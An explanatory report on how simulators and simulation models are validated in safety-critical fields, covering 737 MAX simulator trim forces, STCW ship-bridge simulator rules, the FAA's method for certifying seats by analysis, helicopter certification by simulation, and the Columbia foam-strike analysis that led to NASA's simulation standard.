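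For upset training, sponsors must compare a set of recovery manoeuvres with the simulator's validated range. The instructor must also receive information about the simulator's expected fidelity, the aircraft's limits and the pilot's control inputs. In American's wake exercise, these measures could have helped an instructor notice a pilot using full rudder. They might not have revealed that the rudder was disabled, since a manoeuvre can stay within the validated range while the software suppresses the pilot's inputs.

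### Trim forces in the 737 MAX

The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX simulators involved an ordinary control, the trim wheel. A 737 pilot can adjust the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, with an electric motor or by turning the wheel by hand. In the crashes of Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, false angle-of-attack readings led flight-control software called MCAS to move the stabiliser repeatedly, forcing the nose down.

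The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim motor and tried the manual trim wheel, but the first officer said it was not working, according to the investigators' preliminary report of April 2019. The aircraft was flying very fast with the stabiliser far out of position. When pilots pull back on the column in that situation, air loads on the tail can make the wheel extremely hard to turn.

In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that it had corrected the MAX simulator software, which had failed to reproduce some flight conditions. Among other things, the simulators understated the force needed to turn the wheel at high speed. Boeing did not say when it had discovered the problem.

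The simulator fault probably contributed little to the two accidents, because regulators had allowed pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without a simulator session. It was more dangerous in the training that followed, because a crew who practised the Ethiopian emergency on an uncorrected simulator could have learned to rely on the manual trim wheel at a speed where they might be unable to move it.

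Boeing had long marketed the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, but in January 2020 it recommended such training for all of them. The FAA allowed the aircraft back into service that November. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly on one false reading. The FAA also required MAX pilots to complete simulator training that included use of the manual trim wheel.

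## Ship-bridge simulators and the STCW Convention

Maritime rules require a bridge simulator to be realistic enough for whatever the trainee is supposed to learn on it. Simulators for reactor operators and airline pilots have one plant or one aircraft type as their reference. No single ship can be the reference for a bridge simulator, because a newly qualified navigating officer may serve first on a small bulk carrier and then, with the same certificate, on a container ship several times its size.

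The rules come from the International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW), which countries adopted in 1978 through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The details are in the STCW Code, where Part A is binding and Part B is guidance.

Regulation I/12 of the convention applies the simulator standards in Section A-I/12 of the Code to compulsory simulator training. The standards also apply when candidates use a simulator to demonstrate competence or serving officers use one to show they are still proficient. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2008/106/EC* (2008) wrote the standards into EU law.

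### What the Code requires

*The Manila Amendments to the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping (STCW) Code* (IMO, 2010) contains the present text of Section A-I/12. The section requires a training simulator to reproduce what the shipboard equipment can do, with physical realism "appropriate to training objectives", and to have enough behavioural realism for a trainee to acquire the skills being taught. A simulator used for an examination must be realistic enough for a candidate to show those skills. The section defines neither kind of realism, but they seem to correspond roughly to physical and functional fidelity.

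The simulator must also reproduce the equipment's limitations and possible errors. Radar simulators, for example, must show false echoes and the blind sectors that a ship's own structure creates. This requirement is sensible because a trainee who had only used a perfect radar might trust a real one too much.

The section's only numbers are for radar simulators, which need at least two stations from which trainees can each steer a ship and at least 20 other ships for them to detect. These numbers set the size of an exercise, not how accurate the simulator must be. According to a 1996 paper published by the Nippon Foundation, the drafters of Regulation I/12 wanted to leave room for wider use of simulators later. They put recommended standards for non-compulsory types, such as ship-handling and engine-room simulators, in Part B.

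Section A-I/12 has no equivalent of aviation's numerical tolerances. Suppose a real ship needs 800 metres to turn around and its simulated copy needs 700. The error hardly matters to a trainee who is learning when to give way to a ship five kilometres off. But in a bay 750 metres wide, the simulator would show a safe turn where the real ship would run aground. Shipbuilders measure turning circles in sea trials, so the data for a comparison often exist. Under the Code, each country decides whether to make the comparison and how large a difference to accept.

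It is more specific about how people use the simulator. Instructors must brief trainees, give them time to get used to the equipment, and test each exercise to make sure it suits its purpose. Assessors must set explicit criteria, minimise subjective judgement, and use unvalidated scoring methods with caution. But the main criterion is that the candidate performs the task safely and effectively "to the satisfaction of the assessor".

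Under the Code, crew members learn the differences between ships mainly on board. Companies must give new crew members a reasonable time to learn their ship's equipment and procedures before they take up their duties. This makes a generic simulator easier to defend, provided companies actually allow that time.

### One country's numbers

When Dutch inspectors assessed simulators at several training institutes in 2005, both they and the institutes wanted uniform requirements. The Netherlands Shipping Inspectorate's *Guideline for maritime simulators* (2015) shows how much a national authority may have to add. It divides bridge and navigation simulators into five types. Naut A, the most complete, must represent at least five types of ship and offer a 360° outside view. The view must be continuous for 120° on either side of the bow, and a moving camera may cover the rest.

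A Naut A simulator must also reproduce the effects of shallow water and of other ships passing close by. These effects matter in a harbour approach, where a ship can respond quite differently than in deep water. The guideline requires the simulation to be "based on reality" but sets no limit on the error. It also requires bridge equipment to resemble real equipment in accuracy and reaction time, but gives no figures. An inspector can measure the view and count the ships, but has to judge the hydrodynamics some other way.

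### DNV's classes and certificates

Many simulator makers and training centres use the simulator standard from DNV, a Norwegian classification society. Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. DNV first published the standard, now called DNV-ST-0033, in January 2000. The 2023 edition, *Maritime simulator systems*, gives criteria for the functions, equipment and environment that a simulator needs for particular tasks.

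The standard grades simulators by what people can practise on them, with Class A the most complete. *Full Mission Bridge Simulator*, a description by the Swedish university Chalmers of its own Class A device, lists manoeuvring in confined areas among the operations it covers. Class D is for cloud-based simulators. According to Dry Cargo International's *DNV adds new class for cloud based simulation*, DNV added it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when trainees often could not reach a training centre.

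DNV's *Statement of Compliance* (2025) for K-Sim Navigation, a widely sold bridge simulator, lists 32 STCW competences and the classes that cover each one.

| Class | Competences covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | Handling a ship in all conditions; operating the engines by remote control |
| B | 29 | Planning a voyage; keeping a safe navigational watch; sailing in polar waters |
| C | 13 | Using radar and electronic charts; responding to emergencies |
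| D | 13 | The same as Class C |

DNV and the Dutch inspectorate have interpreted the Code differently for the competence "manoeuvre the ship", which every junior navigating officer needs. The Dutch guideline requires one of its two bridge simulators, whereas DNV lists the competence under all four classes, including the cloud-based one. Either reading may be reasonable, since a trainee can learn the principles of manoeuvring on a laptop, but a phrase like "appropriate to training objectives" isn't specific enough to determine which is right.

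DNV's *Certification of maritime simulator systems* describes two stages of certification. First, DNV's experts assess the design and performance of a manufacturer's simulator and issue a statement of compliance. A training centre that buys the simulator can then apply for a product certificate, which covers the installation at that centre and names its class. DNV GL (2017), as the society was then called, issued a five-year product certificate for a bridge simulator in Trondheim. Under its terms, the K-Sim statement of compliance may lapse after any significant change in the simulation's performance.

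The certificate covers only part of the training. DNV assumes that the centre has a quality system for its instructors and assessors, and that the national maritime authority has approved the course. The K-Sim statement gives a buyer a list of tasks but doesn't report how far any simulated ship departs from a real one. An airline's qualification test guide, by contrast, contains the measured differences between simulator and aircraft. DNV can issue separate statements for components such as hydrodynamic ship models, where an error in the turning circle would lie.

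### Simulator days for sea days

Until recently, the STCW Convention treated simulator time as a supplement to time at sea, not a replacement for it. An officer's first certificate normally requires 12 months of seagoing service within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. The convention's annex, as published by the Macau government, defines seagoing service as service on board a ship. However, Article IX lets a country adopt a different arrangement if it considers the result at least as safe, and several countries have used it to give credit for simulator time.

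The Netherlands notified IMO of such an arrangement for bridge simulators in 2001 and for engine-room simulators in 2014. IMO's *Equivalent arrangement accepted under article IX* sets out the rates at which simulator time counts as sea time for Dutch cadets who divide their time equally between the two types of simulator.

| Days in simulators | Days of sea service credited | Sea days per simulator day |
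|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 15 | 60 | 4 |

The last five days of the course count as 30 days at sea, twice as many as the previous five. Cadets are unlikely to learn twice as fast in their third week, so the higher rate may be meant to encourage them to complete the full course.

The credit also depends on how the centre runs the course. The Dutch authorities consider the level of simulation, the number of cadets sharing the simulator, the ratio of students to teachers, and how much the course emphasises emergencies and other unusual situations. These are good conditions, since a cadet who spends most of a day watching three others steer gets little practice.

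The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency approved a bridge-watchkeeping course in 2020. Cyprus Shipping News' *New simulator training experience approved for seafarers* (2020) reported that the course could replace up to two months at sea. *Survey on the use of simulators in UK training*, by the Nautilus Federation, a federation of seafarers' unions, describes a pilot project with a lower limit. Five days in a full-mission simulator (the maritime term for full-scope) counted as 15 days at sea, up to a maximum of 30 days. The agency would use the results to decide whether to end the scheme, keep that limit or raise it to two months.

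The exchange rate between simulator time and sea time has varied widely for decades. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard counted each simulator day as up to six sea days, according to the US National Research Council's report *Simulated Voyages* (1996).

### Whether simulator-trained officers are as good

The Dutch notice to IMO cites research in which students with simulator training reached a higher level of competence than students without it. It doesn't give the number of students, the test they took or the size of the difference. If the simulator group had the training in addition to the usual sea time, the result shows that simulator training is useful, but not that it can replace time at sea. If the final test was in a simulator, the simulator group had an advantage, as in the quasi-transfer experiments on pilots.

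In *Lifelong learning*, Uitterhoeve and van Leunen make the narrower claim that cadets learn certain competences more efficiently in a simulator than at sea. This is easy to believe, because a cadet on an ocean crossing may go a whole day without meeting another ship, while an instructor can arrange a dozen close encounters in a morning. But the claim covers only those competences, and a month's credit toward sea service also removes a month of learning everything else at sea.

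The Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/HTW 12 (London, 23-27 February 2026)* (2025) includes a draft submission to IMO in which EU countries list their evidence. The list has 20 items, not counting four earlier IMO papers. Many concern general theories of learning, and others concern flight simulators or drone pilots. Only three titles refer directly to substituting simulator time for sea time or comparing the two, and all three items appear to be Dutch. The Government of the Netherlands returned to the question in *Seagoing service and simulator training* (2025), a study of how well simulators replace part of the required sea service.

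Opponents say that cadets learn some things at sea that no simulator provides. In a briefing paper reported by Sea and Job, the Maritime Professional Council mentions accumulated fatigue, real accountability and the gradual development of a "seaman's eye". The council sees no convincing evidence that countries can cut sea service without reducing safety margins, and fears that simulator training will make new officers overconfident. Its paper relies heavily on a submission by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, so the two should not count as independent assessments.

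Opponents of changing the rule have not shown that simulator-trained officers have more accidents, but those who want the change should provide the evidence. So far they have made a good case for using simulators, but a weak one for any particular rate of substituting simulator time for sea time.

### The 2026 review

IMO is revising the whole convention. In February 2026, its sub-committee on training considered proposals to let simulator training replace some of the sea time required for a first certificate. IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) records that members disagreed. Some valued the judgement and leadership that officers develop at sea. Others pointed out that simulators offer more kinds of ships and emergencies, and help cadets who can't find a place on a ship. India called the change premature without robust evidence and a clear statement of how much sea time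 a simulator could replace.

A working group then reached a provisional outcome under which simulator training ashore could replace up to three months of the sea service that deck, engineer and electro-technical officers need for their first certificates. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reported this outcome on 6 March. More than 37 flag states (the countries where ships are registered) supported it. The EU's 27 members had drafted a joint proposal with the same limit, so they probably make up most of that group.

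The group postponed decisions on the types of simulator and the exchange rate until spring 2027. Three months, or about 90 days, would take 30 days in a simulator at three to one but only 15 at six to one. IMO doesn't expect to adopt the amendments until late 2030, and until then countries can continue to use Article IX.

Countries may agree on how much sea time a simulator can replace before they agree on how good the simulator must be. The EU draft would allow simulator training to replace sea time only if the training is "equivalent" and follows Section A-I/12, but that section contains no test of equivalence. The draft anticipates further work on the section later. Russia had already proposed amendments to the section, but the sub-committee put them on hold because they were outside the scope of the February meeting.

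### Easy to adapt, hard to check

A standard tied to the purpose of training can cover new ships and equipment with little rewriting. In 2025 DNV revised DNV-ST-0033 to cover virtual reality and training for ships that run on ammonia or hydrogen, and IMO did not have to amend Section A-I/12 first. The FAA, by contrast, had to change a federal regulation to add its standard for stall training. IMO's approach also suits countries with different fleets and budgets, because a college that teaches only radar doesn't have to buy a full-bridge simulator.

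A maritime inspector has less to check a simulator against than an FAA inspector, who can fail one that exceeds a published tolerance. If a maritime inspector thinks a simulated tanker stops too quickly, the Code has no limit to cite, and the college can reply that the model is good enough for its course. This was a smaller problem when every cadet spent a full year on real ships, where experienced officers could correct anything they had learned wrongly on the simulator. If simulators replace a quarter of that year, it would be reasonable to keep the Code's flexible wording for most training and add tolerances where the ship's motion matters most, starting with turning circles and stopping distances.

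## Approving aircraft designs by simulation

Aviation authorities sometimes accept simulated evidence in place of a physical test when they approve an aircraft design. An error in the model can then put a weak part into every aircraft that uses the design. The FAA has an established procedure for accepting simulated evidence for aircraft seats. A European research project has tried to extend this approach to helicopter flight tests, whose results are much harder to predict.

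### The seat that must be crashed first

Engineers test a seat by strapping an instrumented dummy into it and suddenly decelerating both on a sled. One test mainly loads the spine, and another throws the dummy forward at 16 g. The load on the lower spine may not exceed 1,500 pounds. The head injury criterion (HIC), a score for the severity of a blow to the head, may not exceed 1,000.

When the FAA proposed such tests for small aeroplanes in 1986, it thought there were too few data to let analysis replace them, but it worded the rule so that analysis could be accepted later. The FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012) quotes the rule for large airliners, which accepts dynamic tests or "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat".

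The FAA explained how to do that analysis in Advisory Circular 20-146 (2003), which it replaced in 2018 with AC 20-146A, *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis*. Like the NRC's regulatory guides, the circular is voluntary.

A company must first crash-test a baseline seat, the design from which it derives a family of similar seats. It usually picks the version it expects to perform worst. Engineers then model the same tests and compare the results. Once the model is validated, the company can use it to look for the most dangerous seating arrangement, which it must still test physically, and to approve changes to the baseline seat without another crash test.

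The FAA does not accept a model that engineers have validated only against another model. This is stricter than the nuclear rules, which allow comparison with predicted plant performance. The rule also prevents a company from moving further from its crash tests by validating each new model against the last. A company also may not use tests of a four-legged seat to validate a model of a three-legged one, or tests of forward crashes to validate predictions of vertical ones.

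### How close the match must be

The company and the FAA agree on tolerances before the work starts. Unless they choose others, the simulated peak loads on the floor, belts and spine must be within 10% of the measured values, and the simulated HIC within 100 units. A model that misses a tolerance may still be acceptable if the company can show that the error doesn't affect the prediction it needs.

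The simulated load must match the peak measured in the sled test and also rise and fall in roughly the same way. The circular gives an example in which the model's peak is only 0.3% off but the error in the shape of the curve is 60%, so the model is clearly simulating a different event from the one on the sled.

The HIC depends on both the strength and the duration of the blow:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

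In the circular's worked example, a dummy in a front-row seat hits a padded wall. The physical test gave a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) of 700 and the model gave 650, well within tolerance. But the model's average acceleration was 12% too low, and the simulated impact lasted 25 milliseconds instead of 20. These two errors partly cancelled out in the HIC. The FAA still treats the model as usable, but only for this type of seat, dummy and crash, near a padded wall.

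Physical tests vary too, and the FAA assumes that HIC results from repeated tests typically spread by 200 units either way. It therefore recommends a ceiling of 890 for predictions, which gives 95% confidence that the true value is below 1,000. With the Hybrid II, one of the two approved types of dummy, the company must also subtract from that ceiling any amount by which the model under-predicted the baseline test. The model in the example was 50 units low, so its ceiling is 840.

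The simulation models the dummy rather than a human passenger, so if the dummy predicts some injury poorly, even a perfect model of the dummy will predict it just as poorly.

### A lighter crossbeam

Suppose a company wants to save weight by fitting a lighter crossbeam under the cushion of a seat that has passed its crash tests. A beam's margin of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, minus one. The original beam can carry 9,000 pounds and the modeled crash load is 5,000 pounds, so its margin is 0.8.

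The FAA limits how far a change may reduce this margin.

| Margin in the baseline seat | Smallest margin after the change |
|---|---|
| 1.0 or more | 0.5 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Half the original margin |
| 0.5 or less | Three quarters of the original margin, and at least 0.1 |

The new beam can carry 7,500 pounds. It also bends more, which changes how the seat moves and raises the load on the beam to 5,200 pounds. The margin is now 0.44, just above the minimum of 0.40. The invented results below assume a Hybrid II dummy.

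| Quantity | Baseline crash test | Model of baseline | Model of new seat | Limit for new seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine load (pounds) | 1,300 | 1,330 | 1,310 | 1,430 or less |
| HIC | 800 | 760 | 830 | 850 or less |
| Crossbeam margin | – | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 or more |

The company can submit this change without a new crash test if the other parts also keep enough margin. It has to check them because a lighter beam may shift load onto an unchanged part. If the load on the new beam were 5,500 pounds, the margin would fall to 0.36 and the company could not use this method, even though the beam would still be 36% stronger than required.

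The margin protects against errors in the model. If the real load were 10% above the prediction of 5,200 pounds, the new beam would still have a margin of 0.31. The same error would reduce the lowest margin the FAA allows, 0.1, to zero. The FAA partly compensates by requiring conservative values for material strength. The steps in the table are somewhat arbitrary, since a part that starts with a margin of 0.6 may fall to 0.30, but one that starts at 0.5 must stay at or above 0.375.

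If the company also significantly changed the material of the fittings that hold the seat to the floor, or the way they carry load, it would have to run new crash tests. Joints and fittings are heavily loaded, and their slack makes them hard to model. The circular also warns that there is little reason to be confident that a model can predict a break if it was validated only against tests in which nothing broke, so a company that wants to predict failure first has to run tests in which parts break.

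Simulation has not always suited the industry's timetable. *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods For Aircraft Seat Certification* (Farina, 2012) describes two seat companies that had tried it and could normally deliver a new version of a seat in as little as three months. If building and validating a model took longer than that, another crash test would probably be easier.

### Grading helicopter simulations

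Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation (RoCS), an EU-funded project led by the Politecnico di Milano, ran from May 2019 to December 2023. European helicopter rules already accept calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing", and FAA guidance counts simulation as calculation. The project tried to work out what a company would have to do to meet that condition. Padfield, van't Hoff and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*, grade the influence of a simulation on the decision at four levels:

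- De-risking: the company uses simulation to prepare for flight tests and find hazards, but still flies all the tests.
- Critical point analysis: simulation helps it choose which conditions to fly.
- Partial credit: simulation replaces some of the flight tests for a requirement.
- Full credit: simulation replaces all the certification flight tests for that requirement.

They also grade how far the prediction is from flight-test data. At the first level, the company only interpolates, predicting behaviour between conditions it has tested. The next two levels add limited and then extensive extrapolation, or prediction beyond the tested conditions. At the fourth, every prediction lies outside the validated range. Engineers who assess medical models use a similar grid to weigh a model's influence against the harm a wrong decision could cause.

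Interpolation is usually safer, but Padfield and colleagues point out that a small extrapolation may deserve as much confidence as a large interpolation. If a company has flown at 1,000 and 7,000 feet, its prediction for 7,500 feet may be better than its prediction for 4,000. This depends largely on whether the physics changes between the tested and predicted conditions. They therefore restrict whole-aircraft models that engineers have merely fitted to measurements to interpolation. A model built from physical laws may be used to extrapolate, as long as its approximations still hold.

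When a requirement sets a numerical limit, the predicted margin is divided by the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose a helicopter must keep a certain amount of pedal travel in reserve, and the model predicts 10 percentage points more than that, with an uncertainty of 4, giving a ratio of 2.5. If at a higher altitude the margin falls to 5 points and the uncertainty grows to 6, the ratio is 0.83, and the real helicopter might not meet the requirement.

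### Which flights simulation might replace

The guidelines suggest a different role for simulation in each of several flight tests.

| Flight test | Suggested use of simulation |
|---|---|
| Stability at medium and high altitude | Partial credit, covering half the range of speeds and altitudes |
| Control at low speed in winds of at least 17 knots | Partial or full credit |
| Engine failure on take-off from a confined area | De-risking |
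| Failure of the system that steadies the helicopter | Critical point analysis, then partial or full credit |

The manufacturer Leonardo had already used simulation in certifying the AW189, for engine-off landings, and the AW169, for loss of tail-rotor effectiveness, according to van 't Hoff, White and colleagues in *Case Studies to Illustrate the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process*. Both conditions are dangerous to test in flight. Leonardo's *Certification by simulation* argues that simulation needs more validation before it should replace more routine and less risky tests, such as those of low-speed control. This seems right, because replacing a safer test avoids less danger, so there is less reason to accept the model's errors.

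### A trial at 12,000 feet

RoCS tried its process on four cases, using models and flight data from Leonardo. In the case on low-speed control, a hypothetical company wants full credit for hovering in wind at up to 12,000 feet but has flown its tests only up to 7,000. Existing FAA guidance allows an extrapolation of at most 2,000 feet for control near the ground, which is 3,000 feet less than the company would need.

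The main technical difficulty is simulating the wake of the helicopter's main rotor. In some winds the wake strikes the tail rotor, which the pilot needs to control the helicopter's heading. Detailed airflow calculations are too slow for a piloted simulator, so it has to use simplified results calculated in advance. Nuclear plant simulators of the 1970s had a similar problem with boiling coolant.

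In this case, even full credit might not eliminate the flights. van 't Hoff and colleagues accept that a company would still need some high-altitude testing to check other things, such as whether the engines draw in their own exhaust. Those flights could supply extra validation data and shorten the extrapolation. Realistically, then, the company would spend less time at a remote test site and get fewer unexpected results there.

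The imagined company would be extrapolating from one manoeuvre to another as well as to higher altitudes. In real tests, a helicopter usually flies alongside a pace car in calm air, because steady winds are hard to find. The company would validate its simulator on that manoeuvre but make its high-altitude predictions by simulating a turn while hovering in wind. The airflow should be similar, but a pilot holding position over the ground sees a different scene and has a different task.

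In a separate stability example, the guidelines describe increasing a model's yaw damping, its resistance to swinging left and right, by 10%. A plausible reason for the change is that wind-tunnel tests had not captured how the fuselage disturbs the air at the tail. An adjustment with a physical explanation is more likely to hold at another altitude than one chosen only because it fits the data. But the explanation remains a hypothesis until someone tests it, for example with more detailed airflow calculations.

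The low-speed case was hypothetical, so it can't show that an authority would have granted full credit. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report to the EU, concluded that simulation can reduce flight testing but not replace all of it. It also suggested simulating potentially catastrophic tests outside the normal flight envelope, although measurements are scarcest there.

### Why a training simulator is not enough

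Some of these tests need a pilot's judgement, so RoCS adapted piloted simulators for them. A certification simulator may have to predict flights that nobody has made, so a training qualification is not enough by itself. Even Level D simulators are qualified mainly by comparison with the manufacturer's existing flight data.

The guidelines take their list of simulator features from training standards and allow training tolerances as a starting point. They also call for a test pilot to compare the simulator with the aircraft on the task in question. In one suggested method, the pilot rates how similar the performance and the required control technique were. This would catch a simulator in which the pilot can hold a steady hover only by working the controls in a way the real helicopter doesn't require.

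The features a simulator needs also depend on the test. For the hovering case, van 't Hoff and colleagues considered a motion platform useful but not essential, while the outside view had to be good enough for the pilot to hold position without flying unnaturally.

### What authorities have accepted

EASA proposed guidance on structural models for large aeroplanes in July 2020. *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) covers many requirements, including those for crash loads, bird strikes, fatigue and flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing. RoCS took the guidance into account but still cited it as a proposal in 2023. DGLR's *Additional information and links*, a handout for a 2026 conference, quotes guidance that engineers should consider how accurate or conservative a method is and compare the new structure with structures already tested. If test and analysis disagree, they must find out why.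 This guidance is similar to the FAA's approach to seats but doesn't set fixed percentages.

The seat method has the clearest official acceptance. The FAA issued another change to its circular in November 2024, which clarified the text and kept the requirement for baseline tests. EASA also accepts AC 20-146A, according to *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022), a paper by the training company Sassofia.

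Researchers and industry have recently published guidance on piloted simulation. The RoCS team turned its guidelines into a book, *Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation and Analysis* (Padfield, van 't Hoff and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026 EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, published ED-342, *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, for aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis. It describes how piloted simulation could replace some or all flight tests of these aircraft's handling, including after failures. EUROCAE wrote it to support EASA's requirements, but EASA does not appear to have formally accepted it yet.

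### Why full certification by analysis has not followed

The seat method works because each new seat closely resembles one that has already been crash-tested. A new helicopter has no such baseline, so its manufacturer must validate the model with test flights before simulation can replace any others. Data gathered for another purpose may omit the measurements needed for validation. Padfield and colleagues therefore expect dedicated flight tests to remain part of the process.

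The guidelines list more than a dozen common sources of disagreement between simulation and flight, including rotor wakes, twisting blades and measurement errors. Several matter most at the edges of the flight envelope, where a company would most like to avoid test flights. Padfield and colleagues write that much work remains before simulation alone could earn full credit for every flight requirement.

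Cost is a further obstacle. The guidelines recommend at least two people or teams in each discipline, so that one can check the other's work, and authorities need to build up their own expertise. A manufacturer can spread the expense over several aircraft. A company that only modifies existing helicopters may have no access to the original design and flight data, and according to the guidelines, flight testing may be more cost-effective for it.

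## The Columbia foam-strike analysis and NASA's simulation standard

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage using a model called Crater, far outside its validated range. They concluded that the crew could land safely. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations, partly because of this accident.

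### What Crater could predict

Brittle insulating tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tougher heat-resistant material, formed its leading edge. Crater estimated how deep a piece of debris would dig into a tile. It was a single equation that engineers had fitted to experiments, so it did not simulate the impact in detail. They developed the original version in 1966 for micrometeoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an equation equivalent to this one:

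p = k × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L and d are the length and diameter of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The factor k increases with the density of the debris and decreases with the strength and density of the tile.

If the shape, speed and material stay the same, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as large in each direction, so the equation predicts a hole about 7.4 times as deep. Nobody had checked whether real tiles follow this rule for such large pieces. The equation also has no term for the tile's thickness, so it can predict a hole deeper than the tile.

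Engineers had compared Crater with tests that used ice in 1978 and foam in 1979 and 1999. The largest test piece had a volume of 3 cubic inches, and each test used a single tile, not a group of tiles as fitted to the shuttle. The engineers tested nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

| Quantity | Crater's tested or stated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
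| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam was about 400 times larger than anything in the tests. The engineers' largest estimate at the time was 1,920 cubic inches, which would have made it 640 times larger. Its speed, density and proportions were within range, so someone who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

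### Two warnings explained away

A Boeing engineer in Houston ran Crater over the weekend after launch. He had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and he had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. Such a hole would expose the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry, which might burn through it. The engineers assessing the debris discounted this result for two reasons. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so they regarded it as conservative. Crater's equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest.

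The dense layer was a sound physical reason to expect a shallower hole, but the equation could not show whether the layer would stop a block this size. The argument from the tests was weaker because it depended on Crater also overestimating the damage from far larger pieces. Crater's accuracy was unknown outside its validated limits, and even the direction of its error could have changed, as in the cooling-loop example.

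The team used a similar equation to assess the leading edge separately. Engineers had calibrated this equation in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long, to help designers choose the panels' thickness. It indicated that debris hitting at more than 15° would penetrate a panel. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths included one in which the foam hit the leading edge at 21°.

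Taken at face value, these results meant a hole in the wing. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21°. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analysed the panels any further. Density alone was a poor guide because an ice cylinder of that size weighs about 0.075 pounds, whereas the foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, some 22 times as much.

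Both equations were used outside their validated ranges, so they could not establish that the wing was damaged. But both pointed to serious damage, which was a good reason to look at the wing. NASA engineers and contractors made three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Managers stopped the effort on 22 January, after asking whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. The team had to prove that it needed the pictures before it could use them to assess the damage.

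### How the uncertainty faded

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater on a piece far larger than any in its database. One of their cases was still unfinished. They nevertheless concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

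An hour later McCormack summarised this orally for the mission's managers, without the team's charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. According to the transcript, he did not mention how far the foam exceeded Crater's limits. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, summed up the strike as a matter of repairs after landing, and the official minutes omitted it.

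The managers asked no technical questions about the analysis, but the engineers also bear some responsibility. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the team never fully presented the assumptions behind its leading-edge analysis. On 27 January, a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They all agreed, although most structural engineers at the space centre still wanted pictures.

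Ham had said on 21 January that little could be done during the flight in any case. The investigators later described a repair and a rescue that might have brought the crew home, so a clear warning about the analysis could have helped save them.

### The foam test

The investigators had a similar block of foam fired at a leading-edge wing panel that had flown 27 times on the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's *Debris Transport Analysis* (2003), a study of how the foam had struck Columbia, helped to set the test conditions. Warwick reported that on 7 July 2003 a 1.67-pound block travelling at 777 feet per second made a 16-by-16-inch hole in the panel.

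The size of the hole surprised the testers, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. A corner of the block hit first in that test, while a flat side hit first on 7 July. Crater's equation has no term for which part of the block hits first, so even a well-validated prediction of depth might have missed the factor that determined whether the panel broke.

The shuttle's original specification required its tiles and panels to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, because the designers assumed that only tiny pieces of debris would hit them. The test block carried nearly 16,000 foot-pounds. According to the investigators' findings published by Spaceflight Now, the panels were much stronger than the specification required. They still could not withstand this block, and nobody had measured their strength against large pieces of foam before the accident.

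The test showed that foam could break a panel but did not reproduce the exact damage to Columbia. Board member James Hallock told Spaceflight Now that the hole in Columbia was probably 6 to 10 inches wide, because a larger one would have destroyed the shuttle before it reached Texas. The test and the film of the strike are together strong evidence that the foam caused the accident. The investigators concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing such damage.

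### Eleven factors

NASA began work on its standard, NASA-STD-7009, in 2005 and approved the first full edition in July 2008. The current edition, revision B, dates from March 2024. NASA asks engineers to rate a model and its results on 11 factors.

| Rated when the model is ready | Rated when the results are ready |
|---|---|
| Source and quality of the data used to build it | How well the proposed use fits the permitted uses |
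| Verification | Source and quality of the input data |
| Validation | Uncertainty in the results |
| Technical review | How sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs |
| Management of development | Technical review |
| – | Management of use |

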